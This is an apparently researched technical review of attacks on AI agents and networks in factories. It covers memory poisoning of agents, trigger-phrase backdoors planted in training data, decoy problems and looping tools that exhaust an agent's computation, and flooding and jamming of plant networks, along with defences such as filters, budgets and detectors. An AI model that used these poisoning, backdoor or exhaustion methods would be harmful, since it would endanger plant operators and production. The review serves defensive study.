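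This result covers a single pair of patients and an attacker who sent only two to four requests. The agent also ranked records by how many characters differed from the request, not by meaning. The large drop may therefore not hold for other memories. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of normal requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients but stayed above 80% for swapped drugs and products.

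For MINJA to work on the oven, the attacker needs a way to write to the agent's memory, at least indirectly, and the false record must resemble later requests closely enough for the agent to retrieve it. A log shared by technicians, contractors and other agents could meet both conditions. The agent must also lack better evidence, or ignore it. A thermometer with years of accurate calibration notes would probably be harder to discredit than one installed last week, and an agent that also reads the wired sensor could notice the contradiction.

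Factory agents may also be more exposed than these experiments suggest. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, found that poisoned memory moved 55% to 67% of answers towards the attacker's goal without a defence. False records from tools or other agents did more damage than those entered by users, and a factory agent may get most of its records from tools and other agents.

### Filters, source labels and agreement

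In the *MemPoison* benchmark, a filter that cleans the memory reduced the share of corrupted answers to an average of 27%, ranging from 8% at the easiest of three difficulty levels to 37% at the hardest. With the filter, the agents still answered 93% of questions correctly when there was no attack. *MemPoison* (2026), an unrelated attack with the same name, targets agents that store only selected information. It remained effective against paraphrasing and against a filter that removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

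Sunil and colleagues built a filter that gives each candidate record a trust score. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it rejected all 23 candidates and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave 82 of 151 candidates a perfect score, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Lowering the trust scores of old records couldn't help, because the poisoned records started with the same score as the genuine ones. The filter could also compare the agent's answers with the dataset's answer key, an advantage it would lack in a plant, where nobody has a key for something like tomorrow's oven temperature.

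Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to screen the requests. A prompt that described the exact trick caught 131 of 135 attack requests in the patient task but none of 135 in the web shop. A general prompt about risky requests caught 123 in the patient task but also flagged 34 of 50 normal requests. When the attack swapped drugs, the general prompt caught 121 of 135 attack requests and flagged only three of 50 normal ones. A plant could write a prompt to catch false sensor corrections, but it might also flag the genuine ones that technicians write.

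Source labels record who or what wrote each entry, which would let the agent give a contractor's note less weight than a calibration certificate. The label must carry over when the agent reuses an entry. If the oven agent applies the contractor's correction and stores the result as its own case, the new record should still name the contractor. Otherwise, after one use, the false claim would carry the same weight as the agent's own records.

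Another defence compares retrieved records and treats any that disagree with the rest as suspect. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one such method, A-MemGuard, compares lines of reasoning, so it doesn't work for memories that store plain facts. Agreement is also weak evidence when the records share an origin, as the oven agent's three copied corrections do. Removing duplicates helps against some attacks. According to the same paper, simple deduplication would prevent an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, which had to store the same text hundreds of times.

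Sunil and colleagues suggest checking important claims against a database that nobody can alter through the agent. For the oven, this could be a signed calibration register or the wired sensor. This suggestion fits Xia's finding that automatic checks worked much better with independent meters than with data the attacker had falsified.

### A phrase that disables the model

An attacker can also poison the language model itself. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute taught models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger phrase and a run of random tokens (the words or word fragments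 that a model processes).

The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and they considered text noticeably degraded at a rise of 50. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

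This attack is both poisoning and denial of service, because it corrupts the training data and makes the model unavailable. Like other hidden triggers, the phrase would probably escape a plant's ordinary tests. If the attacker later put the phrase into the oven's maintenance log, the agent would fail whenever it retrieved that entry. The write path would reject the agent's gibberish as a command, so the PLC would keep its last target. Poisoning can also make a model slow instead of incoherent. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) cites attacks that alter a model's parameters so that certain prompts produce extremely long answers.

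To disable a factory agent, the backdoor would have to survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this, although they cite an earlier study in which gibberish triggers survived such training. They also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. If a plant fine-tunes a model on its own logs, an attacker could poison those logs too. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models on poisoned examples that made them obey harmful requests, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding more clean logs would therefore not reliably weaken the attack.

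### Decoy problems and tools that never finish

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and harder problems usually take more steps. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this by hiding decoy problems in texts that a model consults. The model solves the decoy, then answers the user's question. On questions about Wikipedia passages, OpenAI's o1 used 46 times as many reasoning tokens as normal and still answered every question correctly, so a user who checked only the answers would not notice the attack.

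The same attack increased the reasoning of coding agents by a factor of 1.1 to 12.7, depending on the agent and on where the researchers placed the decoy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, because Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 tokens under attack and Claude 3.7 used 1,710. Those counts don't show how many tokens each model would have used without the attack. The evidence for OpenAI's models is mixed. GPT-5 had a larger relative increase than the older o3-mini on one set of factual questions (6 times against 4) but a smaller one on the Wikipedia passages (20 times against 35).

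Tool calls can greatly increase an agent's computation, because each one starts another round of generation. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tools to repeatedly report progress and request another long input before returning the correct result. On one benchmark, the altered tool raised Mistral Large's output from 87 tokens per request to 57,255, or 658 times as many. On another, Llama 3.3 70B's output rose from 260 tokens to 81,830, but it still completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 98% normally.

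These ratios are so high partly because the normal tasks were tiny. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a similar attack through a malicious add-on in a realistic installation of the OpenClaw agent system. The attack increased token use by a factor of 2 to 16 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a factory agent that already reads long logs and makes several tool calls, this range is probably a better guide than 658.

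Agents can also overload one another. Suppose each of 14 agents, the number at Midea's washing machine plant, responded to every message by questioning the other 13. One message to a single agent would lead to 13 new messages, then 169, then 2,197. A limit of one message per sender per minute would reduce each agent's load to 13 messages a minute, but a genuine alarm might wait behind useless questions. Unlike network flooding, this overload consists of valid messages between authorised agents, so blocking outsiders wouldn't stop it.

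### How late the decision would be

Most of these results are given in tokens, but time is what matters in a plant. The times below convert the measured increases at an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second and leave out any waiting for tools. Actual speeds vary widely between models and computers.

| Attack and model | Tokens normally | Tokens under attack | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy in a text, GPT-5 | 150 | 2,940 | 1.5 seconds becomes 29 seconds |
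| Decoy in a text, o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 1.6 seconds becomes 74 seconds |
| Decoy in a coding agent's add-on, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 7 seconds becomes 92 seconds |
| Tool loop, Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 0.9 seconds becomes 9.5 minutes |
| Tool loop, Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 2.6 seconds becomes 13.6 minutes |

The oven agent may change its target only every ten minutes, so it could tolerate a delay of 74 seconds, although about five new readings would arrive in the meantime. The longest tool loop would take longer than those ten minutes and would also use up the 5 to 10 minutes of warning that Honeywell reports for its assistant. At ENEOS, where operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, the same delay would take up most of that interval.

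An attack on one agent can slow down others that share its computer. Zhou and colleagues ran normal work alongside the attacked agents on a server with eight graphics processors, and the normal work ran at about half speed on average. In one of the worst cases, its speed dropped from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens per second. At that rate, a five-second decision would take about 14 seconds, a delay the oven could easily tolerate. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a reasoning model never stops generating and disrupts service for other users.

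### Budgets, deadlines and a simpler controller

Content filters are poorly suited to these attacks because neither a maths problem nor a progress message looks harmful. Three detectors for malicious prompts missed Kumar and colleagues' decoys, and the monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged fewer than 3% of the tool loops. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o remove irrelevant text before the main model read it. This eliminated the extra reasoning when the decoy was tailored to the surrounding text, but accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 60% without an attack or a filter. Paraphrasing the text limited the increase in reasoning to 1.5 times, and accuracy was 40%. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of 10%, which suggests it included very few questions.

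Limits on tokens or tool calls put an upper bound on the damage. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack usually adapted by using up whatever the limit allowed. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, therefore divided each task into fixed steps and gave each step a single budget,

B = (1 + ε) · max(Ŷ, q),

where Ŷ is the number of tokens the step normally needs, estimated from runs without attacks, q the most its first request could use, and ε a safety margin. Software outside the agent reserves the maximum cost of every call in advance and refuses calls that the budget cannot cover. Retrying a step doesn't renew its budget. An interrupted step can draw on a small recovery fund shared by the whole task.

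Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. The table shows the strongest version of each attack:

| Condition | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Tasks completed, without and with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% and 76% |
| Unwanted text that stays in the prompt | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower with budgets |
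| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The budgets barely affected normal work and kept the oversized result from quintupling token use. They did little against the false timeouts, which increased token use by only 22% but reduced the share of completed tasks from 76% to 43%. Averaged over all strengths of attack, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery fund but only 21% to 31% without it. A budget that only stops the agent can therefore cause the denial of service that the attacker wanted.

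In customer service, the outside software can confirm that a step is complete by looking up the order. But reading back the target on the oven's write path confirms only that the PLC received it, not that the target was correct. A token budget doesn't guarantee a timely decision either, because an agent waiting for a slow tool uses no tokens, so Chen and colleagues' design also includes timeouts and an overall deadline.

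When the agent misses its deadline, a simpler controller needs to take over the oven, and the PLC can already hold a fixed temperature. The write path should then discard the agent's late answer, because it rests on old readings. An attacker who combines both methods could use a false record to make the agent raise the target to 190 °C, then use a tool loop to keep it from correcting the mistake. The PLC would undo this error if it returned to the 180 °C in the batch's recipe instead of holding the last target.

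## Factory network testbeds under flooding and radio interference

A tool loop delays the oven agent by keeping its language model busy. An attacker can cause the same delay by flooding or jamming the plant's network, which may also disturb the PLCs. Researchers study these attacks safely on testbeds, which are physical or simulated copies of plants. The two testbeds closest to a factory include PLCs and operator software but no language-model agent. They show what would happen to an agent's readings and commands, but the agent's reaction remains untested.

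### How a flood stops a machine

Switches, gateways and PLCs hold incoming packets in a queue until they can process them. Suppose a gateway can process 1,000 packets a second, normally receives 200, and has room for 500 in its queue. If an attacker adds 1,500 a second, the queue grows by 700 a second and is full after 0.7 seconds. From then on, each packet that enters the queue waits half a second, and the gateway drops about 41% of all arrivals, including genuine ones. Senders that receive no confirmation resend their packets, which adds to the load.

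A half-second network delay can make a bottle miss the nozzle it should stop under, because a conveyor belt moving at 0.4 metres a second travels 20 centimetres in that time. Controllers also stop waiting for each other's replies when these take too long. In an experiment with *ICSSIM* (2022), a framework for building simulated plants, a flood of traffic made one PLC's response time unpredictable. It sometimes exceeded 200 milliseconds, and the other PLCs then missed the reply.

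*Designing Actively Secure, Highly Available Industrial Automation Applications* (2021) explains that a flood can also tie up a PLC's processor with the attacker's packets, and that other PLCs that depend on its results may then fail too. *Analysis of Industrial Device Architectures for Real-Time Operations under Denial of Service* (2020) measures the effect of flooding on a program that should switch an output every millisecond. Flooding delays the switch or leaves the output stuck at its current value.

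In *A Secure Dual-MCU Architecture for Robust Communication of IIoT Devices* (2019), a flood of network traffic lengthened a commercial PLC's cycle from 10 milliseconds to as much as 100. An oven would hardly be affected, because its temperature changes over minutes, but a machine that positions parts might be. The paper's own design handles network traffic and control on separate processors, and its 1-millisecond control cycle stayed steady during the flood. New targets from an AI agent would still have to pass through the flooded network processor.

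### A bottling plant on cable and on 5G

*Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (Lenz, Michaelides and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWICS, a simulated plant that fills water bottles. One of its two PLCs keeps the water tank supplied, opens the tank's outlet valve when a bottle is underneath, and closes the valve when the bottle is full. The other stops the conveyor belt for each empty bottle and restarts it after filling. An operator's screen shows the state of both PLCs. If sensor readings stop for a set time, the PLCs close all valves and halt the belt.

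In the 5G version, each of the ten devices, including each sensor and valve, has its own radio link to a base station in the factory hall. The links use millimetre waves (around 28 GHz), which allow very short delays but weaken quickly with distance and obstacles. Lenz and colleagues simulated the same 20 minutes of production over Ethernet cables, over 5G in good radio conditions, and over 5G with added noise. Without an attack, production ran normally in all three.

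They then tried four attacks, each in five variants of increasing duration. The flood repeated the operator screen's requests to the first PLC. The other attacks replayed old commands to open the valve, changed commands to stop the belt into commands to keep moving, or blocked a PLC's outgoing messages. The table shows how many spills each attack caused:

| Attack | Ethernet | 5G, good conditions | 5G, noisy conditions |
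|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 0 | 0 | 1 (long) |
| Replayed valve commands | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered belt commands | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Blocked PLC messages | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On the noisy link, the third flood already kept the belt moving after it should have stopped. Full queues dropped packets, noise destroyed others, and the retransmissions delayed later commands. During the fourth flood, the belt started and stopped irregularly, and the fifth caused the long spill.

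The zeros for flooding are partly due to the design, because Lenz and colleagues chose a packet count that would disturb the process without causing a spill. The comparison therefore shows that noise can make a tolerable flood harmful, but it doesn't show that cables withstand floods in general. An attacker might create the noise with a jammer too weak to stop the plant by itself, though the team did not test that combination.

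The other differences between the versions are too small to mean much. Replayed commands caused a spill only on good 5G, because the next genuine command arrived too late to cancel the false one. On the noisy link, an earlier burst of losses happened to shift the timing, so the genuine command arrived in time. The simulation is deterministic, and a slightly different starting time could have produced a different ranking.

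### Jamming from outside the hall

Lenz and colleagues also simulated a jammer outside the hall that transmitted in short bursts, about half the time. An undirected jammer transmits in all directions, while a directed one uses an antenna array, here 4 × 4, to concentrate its signal on the target.

The first measure was jitter, the variation in delay. The researchers took 10 milliseconds as the limit for time-critical industrial uses. The directed jammer raised jitter to this limit with only slightly more power than a legitimate device, which transmits at 23 dBm, or 0.2 watts. Average delay can stay below 1 millisecond even when jitter exceeds the limit, so a plant that monitors only the average could miss the attack.

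As the jammer's power increased, retransmissions first rose because devices repeated damaged packets, then fell because communication had collapsed. Few retransmissions can therefore mean either a very good link or one that has failed.

The third measure was the share of time the belt stood still. This is about 55% in normal operation, since the belt waits while each bottle fills. Directed jamming raised it to 80% at about 30 dBm, while undirected jamming needed about 55 dBm. Lenz and colleagues conclude that directed jamming needs about half the power for the same disruption. But dBm is a logarithmic scale:

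power in milliwatts = 10^(dBm/10).

Directed jamming needed 1 watt (30 dBm) rather than about 316 watts (55 dBm), so it is a much greater threat than the paper's wording suggests.

The 80% figure also indicates that the plant recovered quickly. If the belt stood still whenever the jammer was on and for its normal 55% of the time otherwise, it would be stationary for 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 55% = 77.5% of the time. This is close to 80%, so the line must have resumed soon after the jammer stopped transmitting.

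Encryption would not hide the plant's process cycle from such an attacker. In the simulation, a receiver outside the hall could infer the cycle from when devices transmitted. A reactive jammer, like the one Cetinkaya and colleagues model, could then jam transmissions at the moments that matter most.

*On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming* (2026) found in experiments that millimetre-wave links with wide channels kept delays below 10 milliseconds under active jamming, though results from one hall may not apply to another. The paper recommends combining such links with a secured zone around the plant, which forces an attacker to transmit from further away and with more power.

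### Losing the supervisor but keeping the PLCs

*CoFacS* (Lenz, Schachtschneider and colleagues, 2025) simulates a complete production line with a gripper, a warehouse, a furnace, a mill and a sorting station, each with its own PLC. It copies a table-sized training factory that moves small coloured cylinders through these five stations.

CoFacS's readings for the gripper's position and rotation deviated from the physical model's by at most 0.11% over four runs of each factory in normal operation. The team also found nearly identical behaviour under two harmless attacks, removing a cylinder and blocking the gripper. They could not compare more dangerous attacks, such as commands that keep the furnace on too long, because these might have damaged the physical model.

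For the jamming experiment, Lenz and colleagues connected the supervisory software to the PLCs through a real 5G link, with a smartphone as the receiver. When a second radio jammed the link, all communication across it stopped. Operators could no longer monitor the line, order products or change the furnace time.

The PLCs' links to the machines did not use 5G, so the PLCs probably could have finished the work in progress with their last settings after the jamming began, but the researchers don't report what the line did. In SWICS, the same kind of attack stopped production because the sensors and valves depended on the radio.

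If an agent replaced the supervisory software, it would lose the ability to monitor or change the line while the machines kept running. This is safe only as long as the last settings remain suitable. In CoFacS, the furnace time belongs to a particular order, so the line would eventually run out of orders and wait. The oven's PLC might keep a target of 180 °C for a batch that needs 170 °C. A plant could prevent this by tying each target to a batch number, so that the PLC loads the next target from a local recipe or waits for someone to enter one.

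A restored link can also cause trouble. Suppose the agent sends a target of 185 °C, receives no confirmation, and later sends 190 °C. If the network has queued both commands, they may reach the PLC together, long after they were needed. The write path should discard them like any other late answer, and the agent should wait for a fresh reading before deciding again.

### Traffic-based and process-based detectors

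Both teams tested intrusion detection systems on their simulated plants. Two of the detectors examine network traffic. The timing detector learns the usual gaps between packets, and the sequence detector learns their usual order. Two others examine the process. MinMax checks whether each value stays within the range it had during training, and SteadyTime checks whether values stay unchanged for their usual length of time.

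In CoFacS, all four detectors caught the two attacks that used false commands. The third attack was a scan, in which the attacker queries devices to learn about them. Both traffic-based detectors caught it. MinMax missed it because the scan did not push any process value out of range. SteadyTime raised an alarm when the scan delayed some updates, but the alarm came late. Three attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate.

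The SWICS team tested only the two traffic-based detectors, but on 20 attacks:

| Conditions in training | Conditions in the test | Timing detector | Sequence detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | Ethernet | 19 detected, no false alerts | 5 detected |
| 5G, good | 5G, good | 19 detected, 4 false alerts | 5 detected |
| 5G, noisy | 5G, noisy | 15 detected, 17 false alerts | Worse than on good 5G |
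| 5G, good | 5G, noisy | Constant false alerts | Constant false alerts |
| 5G, noisy | 5G, good | 15 detected, fewer false alerts | 5 detected |

Lenz and colleagues attribute the sequence detector's 15 misses to its tolerance for small changes in packet order. The types of attack it missed can't be identified from the totals. On the noisy link, most of the timing detector's false alerts came near the end and obscured its last four correct ones, so an operator could have recognised only 11 attacks.

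Neither choice of training data works well for an operator. A detector trained in good conditions raises constant false alerts and becomes useless when the radio link deteriorates, so staff may switch it off. An attacker could cause this deliberately with mild interference. A detector trained on noisy data avoided the constant alerts but missed a quarter of the attacks even in good conditions.

The SWICS team left out process-based detectors because, in its view, a fluctuating radio link does not affect them. That is true only if the detectors receive their readings by another route or can cope with gaps. They can also miss false readings. MinMax could accept a false oven reading of 165 °C, because the oven passes through that temperature whenever it warms up. Both traffic-based detectors would also accept the reading if it arrived on time and in the right order.

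### Blocking, limiting and separating traffic

Das, Werth and Morris (2025), in *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers*, put a detector inside the PLC and tested it on a model of an oil terminal. Every packet passes through the detector before reaching the control software. The detector examines packet sizes, times and addresses but not content, so it also works on encrypted traffic. Its first stage flags unusual packets using the local outlier factor, and its second stage classifies the type of attack. If the attack is classified as a flood, the PLC responds by dropping all further traffic from that sender.

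The first stage flagged all 28,828 attack records and 97 of 135,352 normal ones. The time needed to block a flood did not depend on packet size or the number of parallel processes sending the packets, but more requests got through when the packets were small. The detector added about 2 milliseconds to the PLC's responses and did not change the PLC's 50-millisecond control cycle over 24 hours.

These results are good, but 97 false alarms is still one in about 1,400 normal packets. A PLC that receives 20 packets a second would have a false alarm about every 70 seconds. Das and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls a trusted computer, such as an operator's workstation, so blocking that computer stops the flood but cuts off the operator. An agent running on the same machine would lose its access too, and an attacker who could forge the agent's address might trigger the block on purpose.

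Rate limits are less drastic because they only slow a sender down. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a defence for industrial networks that keeps changing the addresses an attacker can see. More than 10,000 messages a second would overwhelm the computer that manages these changes, so the design allows each sender 1,000 a second and temporarily blocks persistent offenders. Eleven senders at this limit could still overwhelm the computer together. The paper acknowledges a similar weakness in its limit on suspicious probes, which attackers can evade by changing their source address after each block.

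Factory Ethernet has a more precise version of this control. *Impact of Packet Loss and Timing Errors on Scheduled Periodic Traffic* (2025) explains how a switch can check every data stream against an allowed packet size, rate and time window, and drop packets that do not conform. *P4-TAS* (2025) notes that the time windows protect scheduled traffic from packets that arrive outside their slots. Such windows suit a sensor that reports at fixed intervals. A language-model agent sends commands at irregular times, so a rate limit would suit it better than a narrow window, which would discard a genuine command that arrived late.

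Some denial-of-service attacks need very little traffic. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) describes an attack that opened 245 connections over about 50 minutes at an electric car charging site. The connections filled a network switch's table of 1,000 forwarding rules, so the switch could not accept new ones. A detector that looks for high traffic volume would have missed this attack. Factories whose switches use similar tables would need to monitor how full the tables are.

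Segmentation divides a network to keep trouble in one part from spreading to the others. 5G networks can do this with slices, which are virtual networks that run on shared equipment. *Slice Isolation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested slices with a one-minute flood of 10,000 packets a second. Delays on neighbouring slices rose sharply as soon as the flood began. In a version that gave critical slices their own hardware and network software, two slices were unaffected. A factory could separate the agent's traffic from office traffic in this way, but it would have to pay for the separate equipment. A jammer could also still disrupt all the slices that use the same radio channel.

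Redundant paths help when only one route fails. *Frame Replication and Elimination for Reliability in Time-Sensitive Networks* (Danielis, Parzyjegla and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard for smart factories that sends copies of a packet along separate paths and removes the duplicates before delivery. *Performance Evaluation of Parallel Wi-Fi Redundancy with Deferral Techniques* (2025) considers the same principle for industrial Wi-Fi. If two paths each lose 5% of packets independently, both copies are lost only 0.25% of the time. A jammer that covers both radio channels removes that advantage because the losses then occur together. Pairing a radio link with a cable would give better protection, although a flood can still reach both if they end at the same gateway.

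AI agents can also help defend factory networks. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT*, Singh and Roy (2026) placed one agent on each of 25 gateways serving 2,000 emulated factory devices. The agents use statistical models and neural networks to look for suspicious behaviour, then vote on whether to quarantine a device. Singh and Roy report 97.3% accuracy under high load and an average response time of 0.85 milliseconds.

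The voting depends on the network it protects. By default, votes must arrive within half a millisecond, and a valid decision requires responses from 17 of the 25 agents if the system is to tolerate eight faulty ones. A flood that delayed nine agents' votes past that deadline could therefore prevent a quarantine. Singh and Roy assume that no attack disconnects the whole network and that attackers cannot compromise the agents.

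### Near-perfect scores on another network

Most published detection rates come from tests on the same network that supplied the training data. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small detectors on one public dataset of industrial traffic and tested them on two others without retraining. The table gives the range across the four detectors:

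| Test data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset (Edge-IIoTset) | 95% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Traffic from 104 connected devices (Gotham) | 46–61% | 11–18% | 0.18–0.28 |
| Industrial testbed (WUSTL-IIoT-2021) | 67–98% | 5–7% | 0.09–0.13 |

On the industrial testbed, the detector with 98% recall had an accuracy of only 7.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 99% of normal traffic. Flagging every record would have given an F1 score of 0.136, slightly higher than the best score among the four detectors.

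The detectors had learned peculiarities of their training dataset. One relied most on whether a packet lacked a destination port. The port was missing from 40.5% of attack traffic in the training data but only 0.42% and 0.09% in the other two datasets. The researchers had replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories to prevent this kind of shortcut, but the detectors still learned a coarser version of it.

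The test was harsh partly because Hakim and colleagues could use only 16 simple features that they could construct for all three datasets, and one dataset lacked some of those. Detectors with richer data might transfer better. Still, the same features were enough for an F1 score of 0.97 on the original network, so that score did not predict performance on other networks.

Retraining on local data worked for some detectors. On the Gotham data, one detector's F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.64 after retraining on 14,805 labelled local samples. Another reached 0.585 with 2,961 samples but fell to 0.429 with five times as many, and a third never improved. A plant may also struggle to collect labelled attack data from its own network, since it would have to wait for real attacks or simulate them.

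The problem also affects larger detectors and other datasets. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on two other public datasets. Its accuracy was 95.08% and 99.79% when trained and tested on the same dataset, but below 40% when trained on one and tested on the other.

The same caution applies to the oil-terminal detector. Das and colleagues measured 97.03% accuracy for its second stage on a separate recording, but that recording came from the same testbed and truck-loading operation. A plant buying such a detector would have to measure its false alarms on the plant's own traffic before letting it block anyone. Even a well-fitted detector can fail against an attacker who adapts. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) report in *Baiting AI* that machine-learned attackers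 have evaded industrial detectors.

### The cost of a safe stop

Because detection is unreliable, plants also need a safe response to missing data that works even when the cause is unknown. The automatic halt in SWICS can prevent a spill, but it also lets an attacker cause downtime. Directed jamming at 30 dBm reduced the belt's running time from 45% to 20%.

The longer a production line waits for missing data before halting, the harder it is for an attacker to trigger a halt. Suppose a filling line expects ten readings a second and noise destroys one in ten at random. If the line halts after three missing readings in a row, it will stop about 780 times a day without any attack. With a limit of six, it will stop about once every 31 hours, and with a limit of ten, about once in 35 years. But a limit of ten lets the line run for a second without data, during which a belt moving at 0.4 metres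 a second travels 40 centimetres.

The restart procedure matters as much as the shutdown. If staff need 20 minutes to inspect and restart the line, a one-second burst after each restart could keep it idle almost permanently, with the jammer transmitting less than 0.1% of the time. An automatic restart reduces the downtime but lets the attacker switch the machine on and off repeatedly, which may wear it out or endanger someone who has stepped in to inspect it.

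An automatic halt that triggers only when messages stop arriving can also fail to prevent damage. The noisy SWICS plant had an automatic halt, but the long spill still happened because delayed commands prevented timely control. If every arriving message resets the timer, old messages can keep a line running. A timer based on the age of the newest reading would prevent this.

The valves and the belt in SWICS have their own radio links, so a jammer that blocks the sensors may also keep the PLC's stop command from reaching them. A valve that closes automatically when messages stop arriving does not need that command.

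The right response also depends on which link has failed. If the oven loses contact only with its agent, stopping it would spoil parts for no benefit. If the PLC loses the sensor it uses to control the oven, it can no longer detect overheating. A second, wired sensor would let the PLC keep running the oven even then, so jamming would gain an attacker much less.

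## Radio experiments on detecting and withstanding jamming

Plants cannot wire every device, so vehicles, rotating machines and sensors added to old equipment often depend on radio. Their operators need to detect jamming and keep data flowing despite it. Researchers have tested detectors against real jammers in laboratories, and a recent detector, CITADEL, caught nearly every attack in its test. The evidence that data can keep flowing during jamming is weaker, because much of it comes from simulations or from tests with ordinary interference. Researchers do not appear to have tested how an AI agent responds to a jamming alarm.

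### How strong a jammer has to be

Engineers usually express the signal-to-interference ratio in decibels (dB):

SIR = 10 · log₁₀(S/J),

where S and J are the powers of the wanted signal and the jamming signal at the receiver. A difference of 3 dB is about a factor of two, and 10 dB is a factor of ten.

Suppose the oven's thermometer transmits 10 milliwatts from 20 metres away, and a jammer transmits 100 milliwatts from 60 metres away. In open space, power falls with the square of the distance, so the ratio at the gateway is

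S/J = (10/20²) / (100/60²) = 0.9, or −0.5 dB.

If the gateway needs a signal-to-jamming ratio of 6 dB to decode a reading, it decodes nothing at the current ratio of about −0.5 dB. A wall that weakens the jamming signal by 10 dB raises the ratio to 9.5 dB, and the readings get through. Without the wall, halving the distance between thermometer and gateway would raise the ratio to 5.6 dB, just short of 6 dB.

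The ratio of jamming to wanted signal changes when the jammer or the devices move. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) describes a test in which a jammer moved at walking speed near two Wi-Fi devices. Their throughput varied with the jammer's distance from the receiver and with the width of the band it jammed. The ratio at which communication fails also depends on the radio system. For LoRa, a long-range, low-data-rate system, *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) reports that in most scenarios no packets arrived once the jamming signal was 3 dB stronger than the wanted signal.

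### What different jammers do to packets

A constant jammer transmits all the time. It can destroy every packet, and it can keep Wi-Fi devices from transmitting at all, because they wait for a free channel. A sweeping jammer moves across a range of frequencies, so each channel loses packets in a short burst whenever the jammer passes. A pulsed jammer switches on and off, and packets sent in the gaps survive. A reactive jammer transmits only after it detects a packet, which saves energy and leaves the channel quiet between packets.

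Intermittent jamming can look like ordinary interference because radios resend failed packets. If pulses destroy half of all transmissions at random and a radio tries each packet up to four times, about 94% of packets still arrive, though many arrive late. A busy Wi-Fi network nearby could cause the same delays and losses.

Jamming is even harder to recognise when it targets a single device. *Selective Jamming of LoRaWAN using Commodity Hardware* (2017) notes that operators can easily spot a jammer that affects every device on a frequency, but may mistake selective jamming for a technical fault. In an experiment that the 2021 survey describes, selective jamming reduced one LoRa device's packet reception to 1.3% without disturbing the others.

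Factories use a related kind of network, WirelessHART, in which sensors pass each other's packets on to a gateway. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Smart Selective Jamming Attacks in WirelessHART Networks*, report that the supplier Emerson has installed 54,835 of these networks. On a testbed with 50 devices, selective jamming made the network much less reliable without causing it to change its routes. The network's management software replaces a link only when its reception rate falls below a threshold, and Emerson recommends 60% for monitoring and 70% for control. Reception on low-power links normally fluctuates, so moderate extra losses are hard to notice. Comparing each link with its own history might reveal these losses sooner than a fixed threshold would.

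### Detectors that count losses

*An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) describes a detector that looks for jamming in the acknowledgements a cellular network already collects. Counting over a longer period reduces false alarms but makes short attacks harder to detect, and a sensitive threshold flags normal changes in the channel as jamming. With 10,000 acknowledgements per decision, the probability of detection exceeded 50% for both types of jamming tested. A busy cellular link collects that many quickly, but the oven's thermometer, which sends one reading every 15 seconds, would take almost 42 hours.

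*JamShield* (Panitsas, Yigit and colleagues, 2025) detects jamming by combining measurements from several layers of a Wi-Fi network, including signal strength and packet delivery. In tests against constant, random and reactive jammers in an 80-square-metre laboratory, its recall was 90.3% and its false positive rate was 3.9%. The paper also gives a "detection rate" of 97.9%, which doesn't fit its statement that the system missed 9.7% of attacks. The 90.3% figure is safer because the recall and false positive rate are consistent with the reported precision of 88.5%.

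JamShield takes a measurement every half second, so a 3.9% false positive rate would produce about 6,700 false alarms on a day without attacks. The number might be higher in a factory, because Panitsas and colleagues ran their experiments late at night to avoid interference from neighbouring networks.

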